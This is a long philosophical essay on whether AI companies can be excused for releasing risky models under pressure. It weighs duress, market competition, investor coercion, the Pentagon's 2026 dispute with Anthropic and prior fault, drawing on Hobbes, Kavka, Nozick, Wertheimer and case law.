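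Her excuse has limits. She could put her doubts in writing at little risk, and if she stays for months, she should be looking for other work. If she knew the flaw was likely to kill people, needing the wage would not excuse her.

Founders who approve the same release because they fear losing their company have much less excuse. They can stop the release, whereas the tester can only object. They can usually afford to be out of work, and other people will often want to hire them or fund their next venture. If they fear only for the value of their shares, they have even less excuse. Senior researchers may also have a lot of money in shares, but most could find well-paid work elsewhere. A director has perhaps the weakest excuse, because voting against bad proposals is a large part of the job.

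Sometimes employees put pressure on one another. Chant (2014), in *The sane approach to real collective responsibility*, compares this pressure to coercion, and suggests that a group may itself be responsible when it is in a stable equilibrium, in which no member would do better by changing course alone. Suppose every researcher at an AI firm has doubts about a release, but each expects that objecting alone would get them fired and change nothing. Each may have a partial excuse, but their fear does not excuse the company, because its own managers decide whom to fire.

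### How widespread would the fear have to be?

Suppose the board of an AI firm votes by five to two to release a risky model, and four of the five are terrified of bankruptcy. Fear is the dominant motive by Rich's count, but the firm might struggle to prove it. The frightened directors of The Right Guns changed their votes, which is good evidence that the threat moved them. But fear of bankruptcy and hope of profit usually lead to the same vote, so it is hard to tell which one decided it.

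The firm would also have to explain why nobody else resisted. The two dissenting directors could have warned a regulator, and so could any employee who was not afraid. If the founders control the company, fewer people need to have been afraid for the excuse to work. In her thesis, Rich imagines an executive with sole authority to sign a chemical weapons contract, who signs because criminals have taken her child. Rich thinks there is a strong case that the company acted under duress, provided it normally leaves such decisions to one person.

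A firm's claim to duress depends on what its people fear, however many of them are afraid. Suppose a gang took the families of most of a firm's directors and senior engineers hostage and demanded a copy of its most dangerous model. If the firm handed the model over, it would have a serious claim to duress on Rich's account, although she accepts that some acts cannot be excused, such as shooting ten children to save one's own. If the same people were just as frightened of missing a debt payment, the firm would have no claim to duress.

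## Does market competition excuse a firm that does wrong?

Even a firm that nobody has threatened may have rivals that would gladly put it out of business. In 2015 Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that if the bank had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have met its customers within a week, "with glee". AI firms say much the same about slowing down. The reasoning behind Gleeson's answer may be the best excuse that a company under financial pressure has, though he was not quite asking to be excused.

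In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo draw on Thomas Hobbes to turn this thought into an argument. Without committing themselves to it, they ask what someone would have to believe to accept it and how much it would then excuse.

### Hobbes and the market

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people who have no common authority over them, a condition philosophers call the state of nature. People can be in this state towards some people but not others. In a civil war, for example, the two sides are in a state of nature towards each other, but members of the same side are not. Hobbes thought that moral rules still bind people in conscience when they are in this state, so they must want to follow them. But he did not require them to follow the rules in practice when nobody else could be trusted to, because doing so would make them "prey to others".

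Silver and Garofalo propose an excuse with two conditions. The agent has no assurance that others will respect the norms that protect it, and it must break some norm to avoid a serious setback to its vital interests. A person's vital interests include survival and whatever makes a life worth living. They think it would be unfair to blame someone in this position, and that we could not infer from the bad act that the person cared too little about those it harmed.

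An AI firm could claim the state of nature as an excuse more easily than duress, which requires a particular threat at a particular time. The state of nature is a lasting condition, so the firm would not have to name anyone who had threatened it.

Companies do live under governments, which enforce their contracts and stop rivals from blowing up their factories. But governments don't stop a rival from taking all of a company's customers. If a company goes bankrupt after losing a price war, nobody is prosecuted, and consumers enjoy the lower prices. Many market regulations even exist to make competitors more threatening. Silver and Garofalo compare the market to *The Hunger Games*, in which a government makes people fight for their lives under official rules. The rules do not make the contestants any safer. (Most of the contestants are forced to take part, though, whereas the founders of AI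 firms chose to compete.)

### Does a company's survival matter morally?

The people inside a company usually cannot use market competition as an excuse. The police protect them from violence and theft, and in many countries the state supports them if they lose their jobs. Even a founder who has put all her money into a company can survive its failure. So the company itself must claim the excuse, which requires three assumptions.

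Competition can excuse a company only if the company is an agent with obligations of its own. Some theorists regard companies as legal fictions, or as shorthand for the people in them, and on either view there is no company to excuse. Most theorists who accept corporate agency limit it to large or complex organisations, which would include the leading AI firms but not a sole trader.

The company's survival must also be among its vital interests. Silver and Garofalo assume that it is for many companies, but they think this depends on the company's purpose. If a company exists to make money for shareholders, a well-timed bankruptcy might serve that purpose better than struggling on. OpenAI is a difficult case because its Charter allows its mission to succeed through other people's work, so the company could close and still achieve its stated goal.

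Most writers reject the remaining assumption that the company's interests carry moral weight. If they carry none, the company can't defend a wrong by saying that it was protecting them. Several philosophers who treat companies as responsible agents, including List and Pettit, deny them rights because companies are not sentient. The excuse therefore depends on a minority view. Thomas Donaldson gives companies a few minimal rights, such as the right to exist, and Silver has argued elsewhere that corporate agents meet the criteria of numerous theories of moral status.

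Perhaps a company's excuse could rest on the interests of its owners and employees. Kavka, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, holds that a corporation has no significant moral right to survive unless its failure would seriously damage their vital interests. Silver and Garofalo quote the denial without the exception, an omission that matters because Kavka presumes that most businesses fall under the exception. They do answer it, though, by arguing that the owners and employees are not in a state of nature and so have no excuse that could extend to the company. This seems right about AI firms, whose engineers can mostly find other work. It is less convincing about the only factory in a town with a poor welfare system, which fits Kavka's exception much better than an AI firm does.

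### Is a competitive disadvantage a threat to survival?

Even if we grant all three assumptions, the firm still has to show when its survival is at stake. Silver and Garofalo borrow the idea of competitive disadvantage from management theory to settle this. On their account, a firm has an excuse when behaving well would leave it at a substantial net disadvantage and reasonable managers could not see a less unethical way to avoid that. A polluting firm may meet these conditions if every other firm in its industry pollutes too. But it has to show that stopping would really put it at such a disadvantage, not just that everyone else pollutes.

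The excuse of market competition does not cover monopolies, firms that their governments actively protect, or firms that have captured their regulator by shaping its rules in their own favour. A firm that qualifies may still face legal punishment and still owes its victims compensation. Its managers cannot use the firm's excuse as their own.

The leading AI firms compete fiercely, so they are not monopolies, but the excuse has an earlier problem because it treats a competitive disadvantage as a threat to survival. OpenAI's stalled revenue in late 2026 was a competitive disadvantage by most measures, but the company still held $130 billion. It therefore had no excuse if the excuse requires a real threat to survival. Accepting any substantial disadvantage would excuse most companies that trail a market leader, and this would no longer be Hobbes's excuse, which he meant for people who faced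 "certain ruin".

AI firms might do better with the argument about going first. Silver and Garofalo would excuse a firm for being the first to adopt an unethical strategy if moving second would put it at a substantial disadvantage and it had no better way to protect itself. Every AI firm can say that a rival is about to release something. But the lead has passed quickly between OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a firm can release second and recover. An AI firm could reply that the next lead will be permanent, because a company whose models help to build better models may pull away. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and the firm would be using it to excuse the activity that its critics fear most.

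A more serious problem is that these conditions put no limit on the harm. They cover what the firm stands to lose and whether it had a milder option, but not how much its victims stand to lose. This matters less in most of Silver and Garofalo's examples, such as outsourcing that risks exploiting foreign workers, careless lending and wasteful practices. Pollution can kill, but they do not discuss a case in which it does. Read literally, their conditions would excuse a firm that exposed a million people to a risk of death, if it faced ruin and had no milder option.

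I doubt they would welcome this result. They worry that the excuse may cover too much, and say that society could then restructure the market, for instance by creating a monopoly it can hold to account. But changing the market would remove the excuse only for future conduct.

Silver and Garofalo's own reading of Hobbes points to a better answer. If the state of nature holds only between particular parties, AI firms may be in it with one another, but a firm and the citizens it endangers usually share a government. A soldier in a civil war who robs a neighbour on his own side can't use the enemy as an excuse. Likewise, competition might excuse what one AI firm does to another, such as backing out of an informal agreement not to poach staff, without excusing what it does to the public. They do not draw this conclusion, and their willingness to excuse polluters suggests they would resist it.

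### Children in the lift

Kavka (1983) looks more closely at who gets hurt. He imagines two rivals stuck in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a loaded gun at someone would normally be wrong, but each may do so while the other does. Kavka calls this a defensive violation of a moral rule, because it aims to avoid losing out to people who break the rule. Breaking the rule to gain an advantage over people who keep it is an offensive violation, which is still wrong.

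His business examples include Lockheed, which bribed Japanese officials to help sell its TriStar airliner. Its president said that competitors accepted the system and implied that they would have paid if Lockheed had not. Kavka allows defensive violations only under four restrictions:

- No effective legal authority punishes those who break the rule.
- The firm is vulnerable enough for its competitors' violations to destroy it.
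- The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival.
- Those interests outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders, and the harm and unfairness to competitors who still follow the rule.

To illustrate the last restriction, Kavka fills the lift with children who could die in a shootout. He now thinks it "highly debatable" whether either man may keep his gun up, and he points out the parallel with the nuclear balance of terror. The children have done nothing to lose their protection, and the other man's gun does not change that. The same is true of people who might die in an AI catastrophe. If two AI firms cut safety work because each fears the other, they may have no complaint against each other, but the people they put at risk have a complaint against both.

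Kavka also describes a case much like an AI firm's. Company X considers advertising a dangerous product deceptively to protect itself from an unscrupulous competitor. Its owners and staff could probably cope if it closed, while the deception would significantly harm consumers and take business from an honest competitor. X also has some chance of stopping the unscrupulous competitor in court. Kavka judges that X would be acting wrongly, even though it's not certain that it would violate any one of his restrictions. He adds that leading companies have a special responsibility to follow the rules because others will imitate them, which would apply to companies as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic.

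Most of this concerns whether the act is permissible, but Kavka says in a footnote that we might excuse a firm, or reduce its punishment, if the harm to others only barely outweighed what the firm had at stake. That could cover a small bribe, but probably not a serious chance of mass death, which would presumably outweigh one company's survival by a wide margin.

Joseph Heath, a philosopher of business ethics whom Silver and Garofalo quote at length, objects that nobody can tell a defensive violation from an offensive one by looking, and that everyone thinks other people started it. This fits the AI race, in which a firm can present almost any release as an attempt to keep up. But the objection does not affect the restriction about bystanders, since the children are in the same danger whatever the gunmen are thinking.

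### When everyone is doing it

Firms often resort to a simpler claim, that everyone in the industry behaves the same way. The claim has a poor reputation. *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, a reply to the best-known defence of it, says that children try it on their parents without success, and that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there but did not argue that anyone was just because they did what everyone else did.

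*When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (Green, 1991) sets five conditions for accepting that justification. One is that refusing to join in would cause unavoidable harm, and Green counts going out of business as such a harm. Others concern the firm's influence, including whether joining in would encourage undesirable conduct or refusing would discourage it. A struggling AI firm could meet the harm condition but fail the influence conditions if releasing a system gave rivals a reason to hurry.

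Green also considers people who take part in something terrible because refusing would lead to something worse. He calls this the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Their members frequently argued that complicity was necessary to keep control out of German hands and prevent greater suffering. Green thinks the moral logic of this argument was valid, but the argument usually turned out to be tragically mistaken about the facts.

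An AI firm reasons in a similar way when it says that the public is safer with a careful company at the frontier than with only careless ones there. The council members were coerced under threat of murder, which no company faces, so the comparison should extend only to the reasoning. But if people with everything at stake could be so wrong about whether taking part would prevent something worse, a firm that profits from taking part should distrust its own forecast. The firm's claim is also a justification, as in Green's title, and would be just as good if the firm had no money worries.

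### Laws that rivals break

A firm may also find that its competitors are breaking the law and getting away with it. Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, describes a widget industry with thin profit margins, where one large producer starts evading a tax and cuts its prices. The others must match those prices or lose their customers. If they can't pressure the cheat or cut other costs, they will probably have to either evade the tax too or close.

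Hughes thinks that a business should close if it can survive only by evading tax. The argument has two broadly Kantian premises. The first is that the law creates most of the rights to money and physical resources on which businesses rely. The second is that nobody should act on reasoning that they could not consistently endorse in others. A business that evades tax to avoid an unfair disadvantage therefore has to accept the same reasoning from the public. People who thought that the business was cheating them could shoplift from it to even things up, and it would have no moral standing to complain. Since no business can accept that, it has to respect other people's legal claims to resources, including the government's claim to tax, even if it fails as a result. This argument would not excuse Easterday, who kept his nursing homes open with payroll tax that he owed.

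Hughes extends the argument to contract law, tort law and safety regulations. Everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from others, and general moral principles are often too vague to settle this. If a law required AI firms to test models for dangerous abilities before release, a firm would have to obey it even if its rivals did not.

There are exceptions. People may break a tax law if they would lose their only possible livelihood, and so their lives, by obeying it. Hughes's example is domestic workers who barely earn enough to live on and have no other source of support. A custom may also replace a law. In Italy in the 1970s, tax officials expected companies to understate their profits by 30 to 70 percent and billed them accordingly. Finally, some laws are useful but not essential, such as a one-hour limit on street parking. If one removal company ignores the limit and undercuts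 the rest, Hughes thinks the others may ignore it too.

Some rules for AI firms, such as those on the format of a report, might be comparable to parking limits. Rules about how much danger a firm may impose on strangers, such as those requiring safety tests, are different, because the firm's own staff depend on rules of this kind whenever they board a plane. The exception for custom would not do much to excuse a firm that skips the tests. Even if every AI firm skipped them, that would not be a custom in Hughes's sense unless the wider community also found it acceptable.

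Hughes is writing about the law, and an AI firm may break no law when it releases a dangerous model, but the reasoning still has some force in that case. Suppose the contractor wiring an AI firm's data centre skipped an important fire check that no statute required, and explained that its competitors skipped it too. The firm would be furious, so it could hardly offer the public the same explanation for releasing a dangerous model.

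The argument concerns justification, so a firm could accept that it acted wrongly and still ask to be excused. But Hughes thinks competition matters morally mainly because it unfairly threatens people's livelihoods, and still expects people to accept losing their livelihoods when the alternative is ignoring others' basic legal rights.

### Has the firm asked for better rules?

According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath accepts that competition can excuse a company, but only if it has lobbied for a system that would have prevented the wrong. One of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry, where loopholes around 2009 rewarded firms for burning more fossil fuel, and firms did so to avoid bankruptcy. Under Heath's condition, a paper company that took the reward while pressing Congress to end it might have an excuse, but a company that lobbied to keep the loophole would not.

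Lobbying for better regulation is a good test of whether a firm is sincere when it blames competition. Such a firm is saying that it would behave better if its rivals had to, and lobbying is how it can try to make them. Silver and Garofalo add that this lobbying rarely costs enough to put a firm at a disadvantage, so competition does not excuse a failure to do it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If that reading is right, Anthropic ought to be asking for a law that slows every firm, including itself.

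To apply the test to an AI firm, we would have to check which bills it supported and opposed, and which amendments it wanted. General support for regulation is not enough. Suppose a firm backs a law requiring companies to publish safety reports, but opposes giving any agency the power to stop a release. The law is useful, but rivals that publish reports can still release whatever they like, so the competitive pressure remains. A voluntary code has the same problem if firms can leave it whenever they fall behind. Donations and trade associations count too, since a firm can endorse a bill in public while paying someone else to defeat it. A firm may oppose a badly drafted bill in good faith, but then it should propose a better one.

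Heath's test can also conflict with the exclusion for firms that capture their regulator. A large AI firm might campaign for expensive licences that it can afford and new competitors cannot. The firm could say that this passes the test, while critics could call it attempted regulatory capture. One way to tell is whether the rule would have stopped the firm's own riskiest release. If it would only have stopped other firms' releases, supporting it is weak evidence that competition kept the firm from behaving well.

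Even sincere lobbying for a change in the law may not excuse a firm when lives are at stake. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath's wider market-failures approach to business ethics does not rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. His lobbying condition seems to have a similar gap. Suppose a factory owner petitions every year for a ban on dumping poison in the river, but keeps dumping it until the ban arrives. The petitions show that he would prefer a better system, but they don't make the people downstream any safer in the meantime. An AI firm that fails Heath's test has a very weak excuse, but even a firm that passes still has to explain why it went ahead before the law changed.

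### Who may blame the firm?

Silver and Garofalo also argue that even if a firm has no excuse, the rest of us may lack the standing to blame it. This argument does not depend on companies having any moral status. Blaming the firm would be hypocritical if we would probably have done the same in its position. We are also involved, because we set up a competitive market knowing that it would push firms into wrongdoing, and we enjoy the low prices.

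Both points have some force against voters and legislators who welcome the benefits of AI and leave its risks unregulated. They have less force against a researcher who resigned from an AI firm over safety, or a competitor that accepted real losses to hold back a dangerous model. They have almost none against people in countries that did not help design the market, or against children, who have never voted and would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

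Lacking standing to blame a firm is, for many purposes, different from the firm's being excused, although Silver and Garofalo say the two are equivalent. If one thief tells another that stealing is wrong, the second can fairly answer "You're one to talk", but he still has to give the money back. A government that did too little about AI risk may owe the public an apology, but it can still block a dangerous release, because stopping a firm does not require blaming it.

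## Is an investor who withholds money making a threat?

Investors, unlike rivals, ask something of the AI firm they put pressure on. A firm that releases a risky model to satisfy its investors may say that they forced it to. Usually the firm means that they would have refused it more money if it had kept the model back. Such a refusal could be a threat or an ordinary decision not to help.

### Threats, offers and baselines

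Robert Nozick began the modern debate about coercion in 1969 with a list of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies. Roughly, one person coerces another if he wants to stop her doing something, he credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her, and she holds back partly for that reason.

Threats and offers can have the same form. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a salesman will give a customer no holiday unless she pays. To tell a threat from an offer, we ask whether refusing would leave the person worse off than a baseline, which in these cases is what normally happens. People don't normally get hurt for keeping their valuables, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays and the customer is no worse off than usual if she refuses.

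Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat the slave.

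When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is making a threat. Zimmerman (1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases in *Coercive Wage Offers*. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do an unpleasant job. The dealer ought not to sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this too is a threat. Nozick's rule favors AI firms, because a firm nearly always prefers the baseline in which it gets the money.

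Alan Wertheimer's test, from his 1987 book *Coercion*, requires that the proposal be wrongful, in that the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes this second requirement as a moral entitlement to surrender. For example, someone might be entitled to damage a car to save his arm, but not to kill a person to save his flowers.

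Zimmerman objects that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, so we should be able to recognise it before we decide who had a right to what. He also thinks some offers are coercive. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there as an alternative to starving. The island's other factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. Both exploit the man, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper has kept him from something better. On this view, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and the person making the offer actively prevents it.

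In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thinks the millionaire coerces her, even though he did not cause the illness, because she has no acceptable alternative. But if pressure alone matters, a very tempting offer could coerce someone as much as a threat does, and strong temptation is not usually an excuse.

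### Three proposals to the firm

Suppose three people could each keep the test firm in business, and each wants its next model out by June, before the firm has finished its safety work. A new investor will put money in only if the firm meets that date. An existing investor has already promised money but now says it will pay only on the same condition. A lender has a contractual right to call in its loan at any time and says it will do so unless the firm releases the model.

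| Who makes the proposal | Nozick | Wertheimer | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investor | Offer | Offer | Offer, coercive only if the investor blocks better funding |
| Existing investor who owes the money | Threat | Threat, coercive if the firm has no reasonable alternative | Threat |
| Lender entitled to call the loan | Threat, if lenders usually wait | Not a wrongful threat | Probably a threat, if lenders usually wait |

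The firm has no right to the new investor's money and no reason to expect it. If she declines to invest, she has not made a proposal. Her conditional offer could be coercive on Feinberg's view if the firm would otherwise collapse. It would be coercive on Zimmerman's view only if she were preventing the firm from getting better funding, perhaps by persuading other funds not to invest.

Lawrence Alexander objected that Zimmerman's account would make nearly every employer coercive. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an encyclopedia entry, explains his reasoning: capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, and the workers would prefer that, so capitalists who keep it "prevent" a better alternative. By the same reasoning, every investor who kept her money would coerce every firm that wanted it. Zimmerman can reply that he distinguishes actively preventing someone from getting what they need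 from merely not giving it to them. An investor who keeps her own money is normally just not giving it.

Whether the existing investor is making a threat depends on what it promised. If it signed an unconditional contract, withholding the money leaves the firm worse off than it expected to be and has a right to be. Wertheimer would still ask whether the firm could reasonably have refused, perhaps by suing or by finding the money elsewhere. But if the contract made payment depend on a June release, the investor is only repeating terms that the firm accepted.

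An investor may also have paid every year without ever promising to. Zimmerman borrows a case from Daniel Lyons in which a donor has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, yet Zimmerman counts this as a coercive threat. Wertheimer would count it only if the college had some claim to the money. An AI firm that depends on the same backers in every funding round could say it is in the same position as the college. But a college that took a donor's money for years can hardly say it had no warning that the donor might stop.

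The lender, unlike the donor, would be taking back something it had already given. Zimmerman discusses a similar case, in which a man steals a car and comes to need it to earn a living. The owner finds the car, takes it back, and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant task. Zimmerman is unsure whether this offer is coercive. Like the thief, a borrower holds something that someone else may be entitled to reclaim, though the borrower did not steal it.

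Some theorists would object to the lender's condition even though the lender is entitled to call in the loan. Kiener explains that threatening to do something legitimate can be illegitimate if the act has no proper connection with the demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime. A lender has good reason to ask about a firm's cash and revenue, but much less reason to decide when the firm should stop testing a dangerous model.

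A threat can also be too small to coerce anyone. Zimmerman compares how well off the recipient would be after complying with how well off they would be after refusing and suffering the penalty:

u(comply, no penalty) − u(refuse, penalty) ≥ *n*

Here *u* measures how good each outcome is for the recipient, and *n* is the smallest difference that counts as coercion. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can set *n* precisely. "Your money or your life" is clearly above it, but he is unsure about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer. A firm that rushes a release to prevent a small fall in its valuation is in a position more like that of the blazer's owner.

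### When is lawful pressure illegitimate?

English contract law faces a similar question in cases of economic duress. As Esly (2021) explains in *When the Law Says it is Fine to be a Fool*, the pressure must have been illegitimate and the party must have had no alternative but to sign, which resembles Wertheimer's test. A threat to break a contract can be illegitimate, so the firm might escape a deal that its existing investor extracted by withholding promised money. It is harder to decide whether a threat to do something lawful is illegitimate.

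The UK Supreme Court considered such a threat in *Pakistan International Airlines v Times Travel* (2021). Times Travel was a small family business that sold almost nothing but plane tickets to and from Pakistan. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the airline was the only operator of those flights and could end their agreement on a month's notice. Times Travel claimed that the airline owed it commission. The airline threatened to end the agreement unless Times Travel signed a new contract giving up its claims.

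The High Court let Times Travel escape the new contract, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and the Supreme Court sided with the airline. The Supreme Court accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* notes that the Court cited only two sets of circumstances in which it might. In the first, someone exploits knowledge of a crime, for example by threatening to report a person unless they agree to a deal. In the second, someone facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to put the claimant in a weak position, then pressures the claimant to drop the claim.

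The first of these exceptions is close to the philosophers' idea of blackmail, and the second is close to Zimmerman's kidnapper, who creates the weakness he then exploits. The airline's monopoly gave it great power over Times Travel, but that power alone did not amount to duress. An AI firm with only one willing investor would be in much the same position as Times Travel. A new investor who insists on a faster release, or a lender who enforces its loan, probably has not committed duress, however desperate the firm is.

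The rule is this narrow partly to accommodate commerce, since businesses exploit each other's weaknesses in many ordinary negotiations. A philosopher could therefore accept the ruling and still think the airline treated its agent badly. But the ruling makes it hard for a firm to argue that investors coerced it merely by having money it needed.

### Coercion without an excuse

Even if an investor coerced the firm, the firm might still have no excuse. Kiener imagines someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat wrongs you, but it does not reduce your blame for the killing. He reports that some theorists therefore use different concepts of coercion to judge the coercer, the coerced person's blame and the validity of the coerced person's consent.

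Wertheimer (1997), in *Remarks on Coercion and Exploitation*, makes the same point using the example of a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may refuse to admit the confession, and the accomplices he betrayed may still blame him for giving in. Wertheimer sees no need for a single answer to whether the police coerced the confession.

Zimmerman suggests that someone who kills under a threat may have been coerced and still have had a prior obligation to resist. A firm could then truthfully say that its investors coerced it, and the public could still reply that the firm should have refused.

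There is also a practical reason to be strict about excusing people who give in to threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that coercion, unlike a storm, responds to incentives. If we readily excuse people who give in, giving in becomes more reasonable and threats work better. An investor who wants a faster release would have more to gain from threatening a firm that expects the public to forgive it than one that expects to be blamed, because the second firm would have more reason to refuse.

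### What did OpenAI's investors demand?

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the largest venture capital round in history according to *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024). Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's 2025 investment reportedly had a tighter deadline. SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round and put in up to $30 billion itself, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

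These conditions gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to restructure, but they look more like the terms of offers than threats. SoftBank attached its condition when it offered the full sum, not after promising it, and OpenAI accepted. Investors in the 2024 round who asked for their money back would have been like the lender, using a right that OpenAI gave them when it took the money. Neither proposal was wrongful on Wertheimer's test, unless OpenAI already had a claim to the money on better terms. Zimmerman would ask whether the investors had kept other funding away, and there is no obvious sign that they had.

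OpenAI's board also used the language of bargaining, writing in December 2024 that investors "want to back us" but needed a less unusual structure. The existing cap on profits may have led some investors to decline earlier rounds, as Hays notes, but declining to buy shares with a capped return does not threaten anyone.

OpenAI also had some room to negotiate, since SoftBank stood by its commitment after the non-profit kept control. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, meeting both deadlines.

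The reported conditions also concerned OpenAI's structure, and none of them required it to release a particular model or cut a safety test. The firm might still say that investors had coerced it into whatever it later did to earn them a return. Nozick raised a similar question and left it open. If someone coerces you into doing something that can be done in only two ways, has he also coerced you into the way you chose? An AI firm usually has more than two ways to earn money. Even if investors had coerced it into seeking higher profits, it would still have to explain why it sought them through a dangerous release.

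### What can shareholders compel?

An investor who already owns shares might have a different kind of power, because shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out its directors. Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no such power, because of the votes its trust and founders hold. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders also have a majority of the votes in electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if every other shareholder wanted a faster release, they could not win such a vote without the founders.

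Anthropic also issues shares with no vote except where the law requires one, held mainly by strategic business partners. A partner that also supplies computing might have considerable power over Anthropic, but through the supply contract, not the shares.

Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's caution can complain, sell their shares or refuse to buy more. If enough of them sell, the share price will fall, and raising money will cost the company more. That could hurt, but nobody owes Anthropic a high share price. Directors whom shareholders could remove would risk only their positions by refusing to give in, and Anthropic's directors have much less excuse for giving in than they do.

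OpenAI's shareholders cannot replace its board either, because the non-profit Foundation appoints the directors. Before the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's general duty, which is to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. An OpenAI director who voted for a risky release to please investors would be relying on a consideration that the terms exclude, so he could not plead that investors had left him no choice. However, the terms do not oblige anyone to fund the company, and a director might argue, as a justification rather than an excuse, that OpenAI must stay in business to fulfil its mission.

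### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's conduct in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic looks much more like coercion than anything Anthropic's investors are known to have done. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

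Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had already announced in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

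The government says it was protecting its systems from a security risk, and courts have split on that claim. Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that letting the department or its contractors continue to build Claude into the department's systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

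On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

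If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, it would have resembled the new investor, since customers are free to buy elsewhere. The designation went further because it also affected what contractors could use in the department's systems. An American software company would not normally expect this for refusing a contract term, so the government made Anthropic worse off compared with what usually happens. Whether it made Anthropic worse off than it ought to be depends on questions still before the courts. If the designation was retaliation, threatening to impose it would easily pass the first part of Wertheimer's test. But if Claude really was a security risk, the government may have done only what it was entitled to do.

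On Nozick's account, however, the Pentagon at most attempted to coerce Anthropic, because Anthropic refused. Anthropic therefore has no coerced act to excuse, and its refusal is more useful as evidence of how much pressure a firm can withstand.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute over its refusal could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet the company kept growing and went public in November, so it could afford to lose a powerful customer.

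Anthropic had just announced a $30 billion investment when it turned Hegseth down. A company with a few weeks of cash left might have signed. Delaying a major model could also cost more than losing government business, because customers of every kind might leave for a rival. The episode therefore does not prove that Anthropic could afford a long delay.

Anthropic kept two limits on the use of its models when Hegseth demanded that it drop them, even though the government could punish it for refusing. That makes a general claim of helplessness harder to believe. Investors have far less power over Anthropic than the government has, so if the company says they prevented it from being more careful, it should explain why it could refuse the government but not them.

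## Does a firm lose the excuse if it created the pressure?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had plenty of money. Another firm might have too little to refuse anyone, and might be in that position because it signed contracts it could pay for only if everything went well. Lawyers call this prior fault, meaning blameworthy conduct that created the situation in which someone later claims a defence. Legal systems differ over how much fault it takes to lose the defence, and many theorists think it should still be available.

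### How much fault does it take?

Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk and negligent if they miss a risk they should have noticed. Under section 2.09, someone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable cannot plead duress to any offence. Someone who did so negligently loses the defence only for offences that can be committed negligently, such as negligent homicide.

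Section 3.02 covers necessity, where the defendant claims to have done the right thing rather than asking to be excused, and it is more lenient towards reckless people. They lose the defence only for offences that can be committed recklessly. Suppose a hiker recklessly ignores a blizzard warning and has to break into a cabin to survive. He can still plead necessity if the offence requires him to have acted knowingly or on purpose. If a courier recklessly works for a gang that then forces him at gunpoint to break into the cabin, he cannot plead duress to the same offence. He may still argue that breaking in was the lesser evil, because the Code considers the two defences independently.

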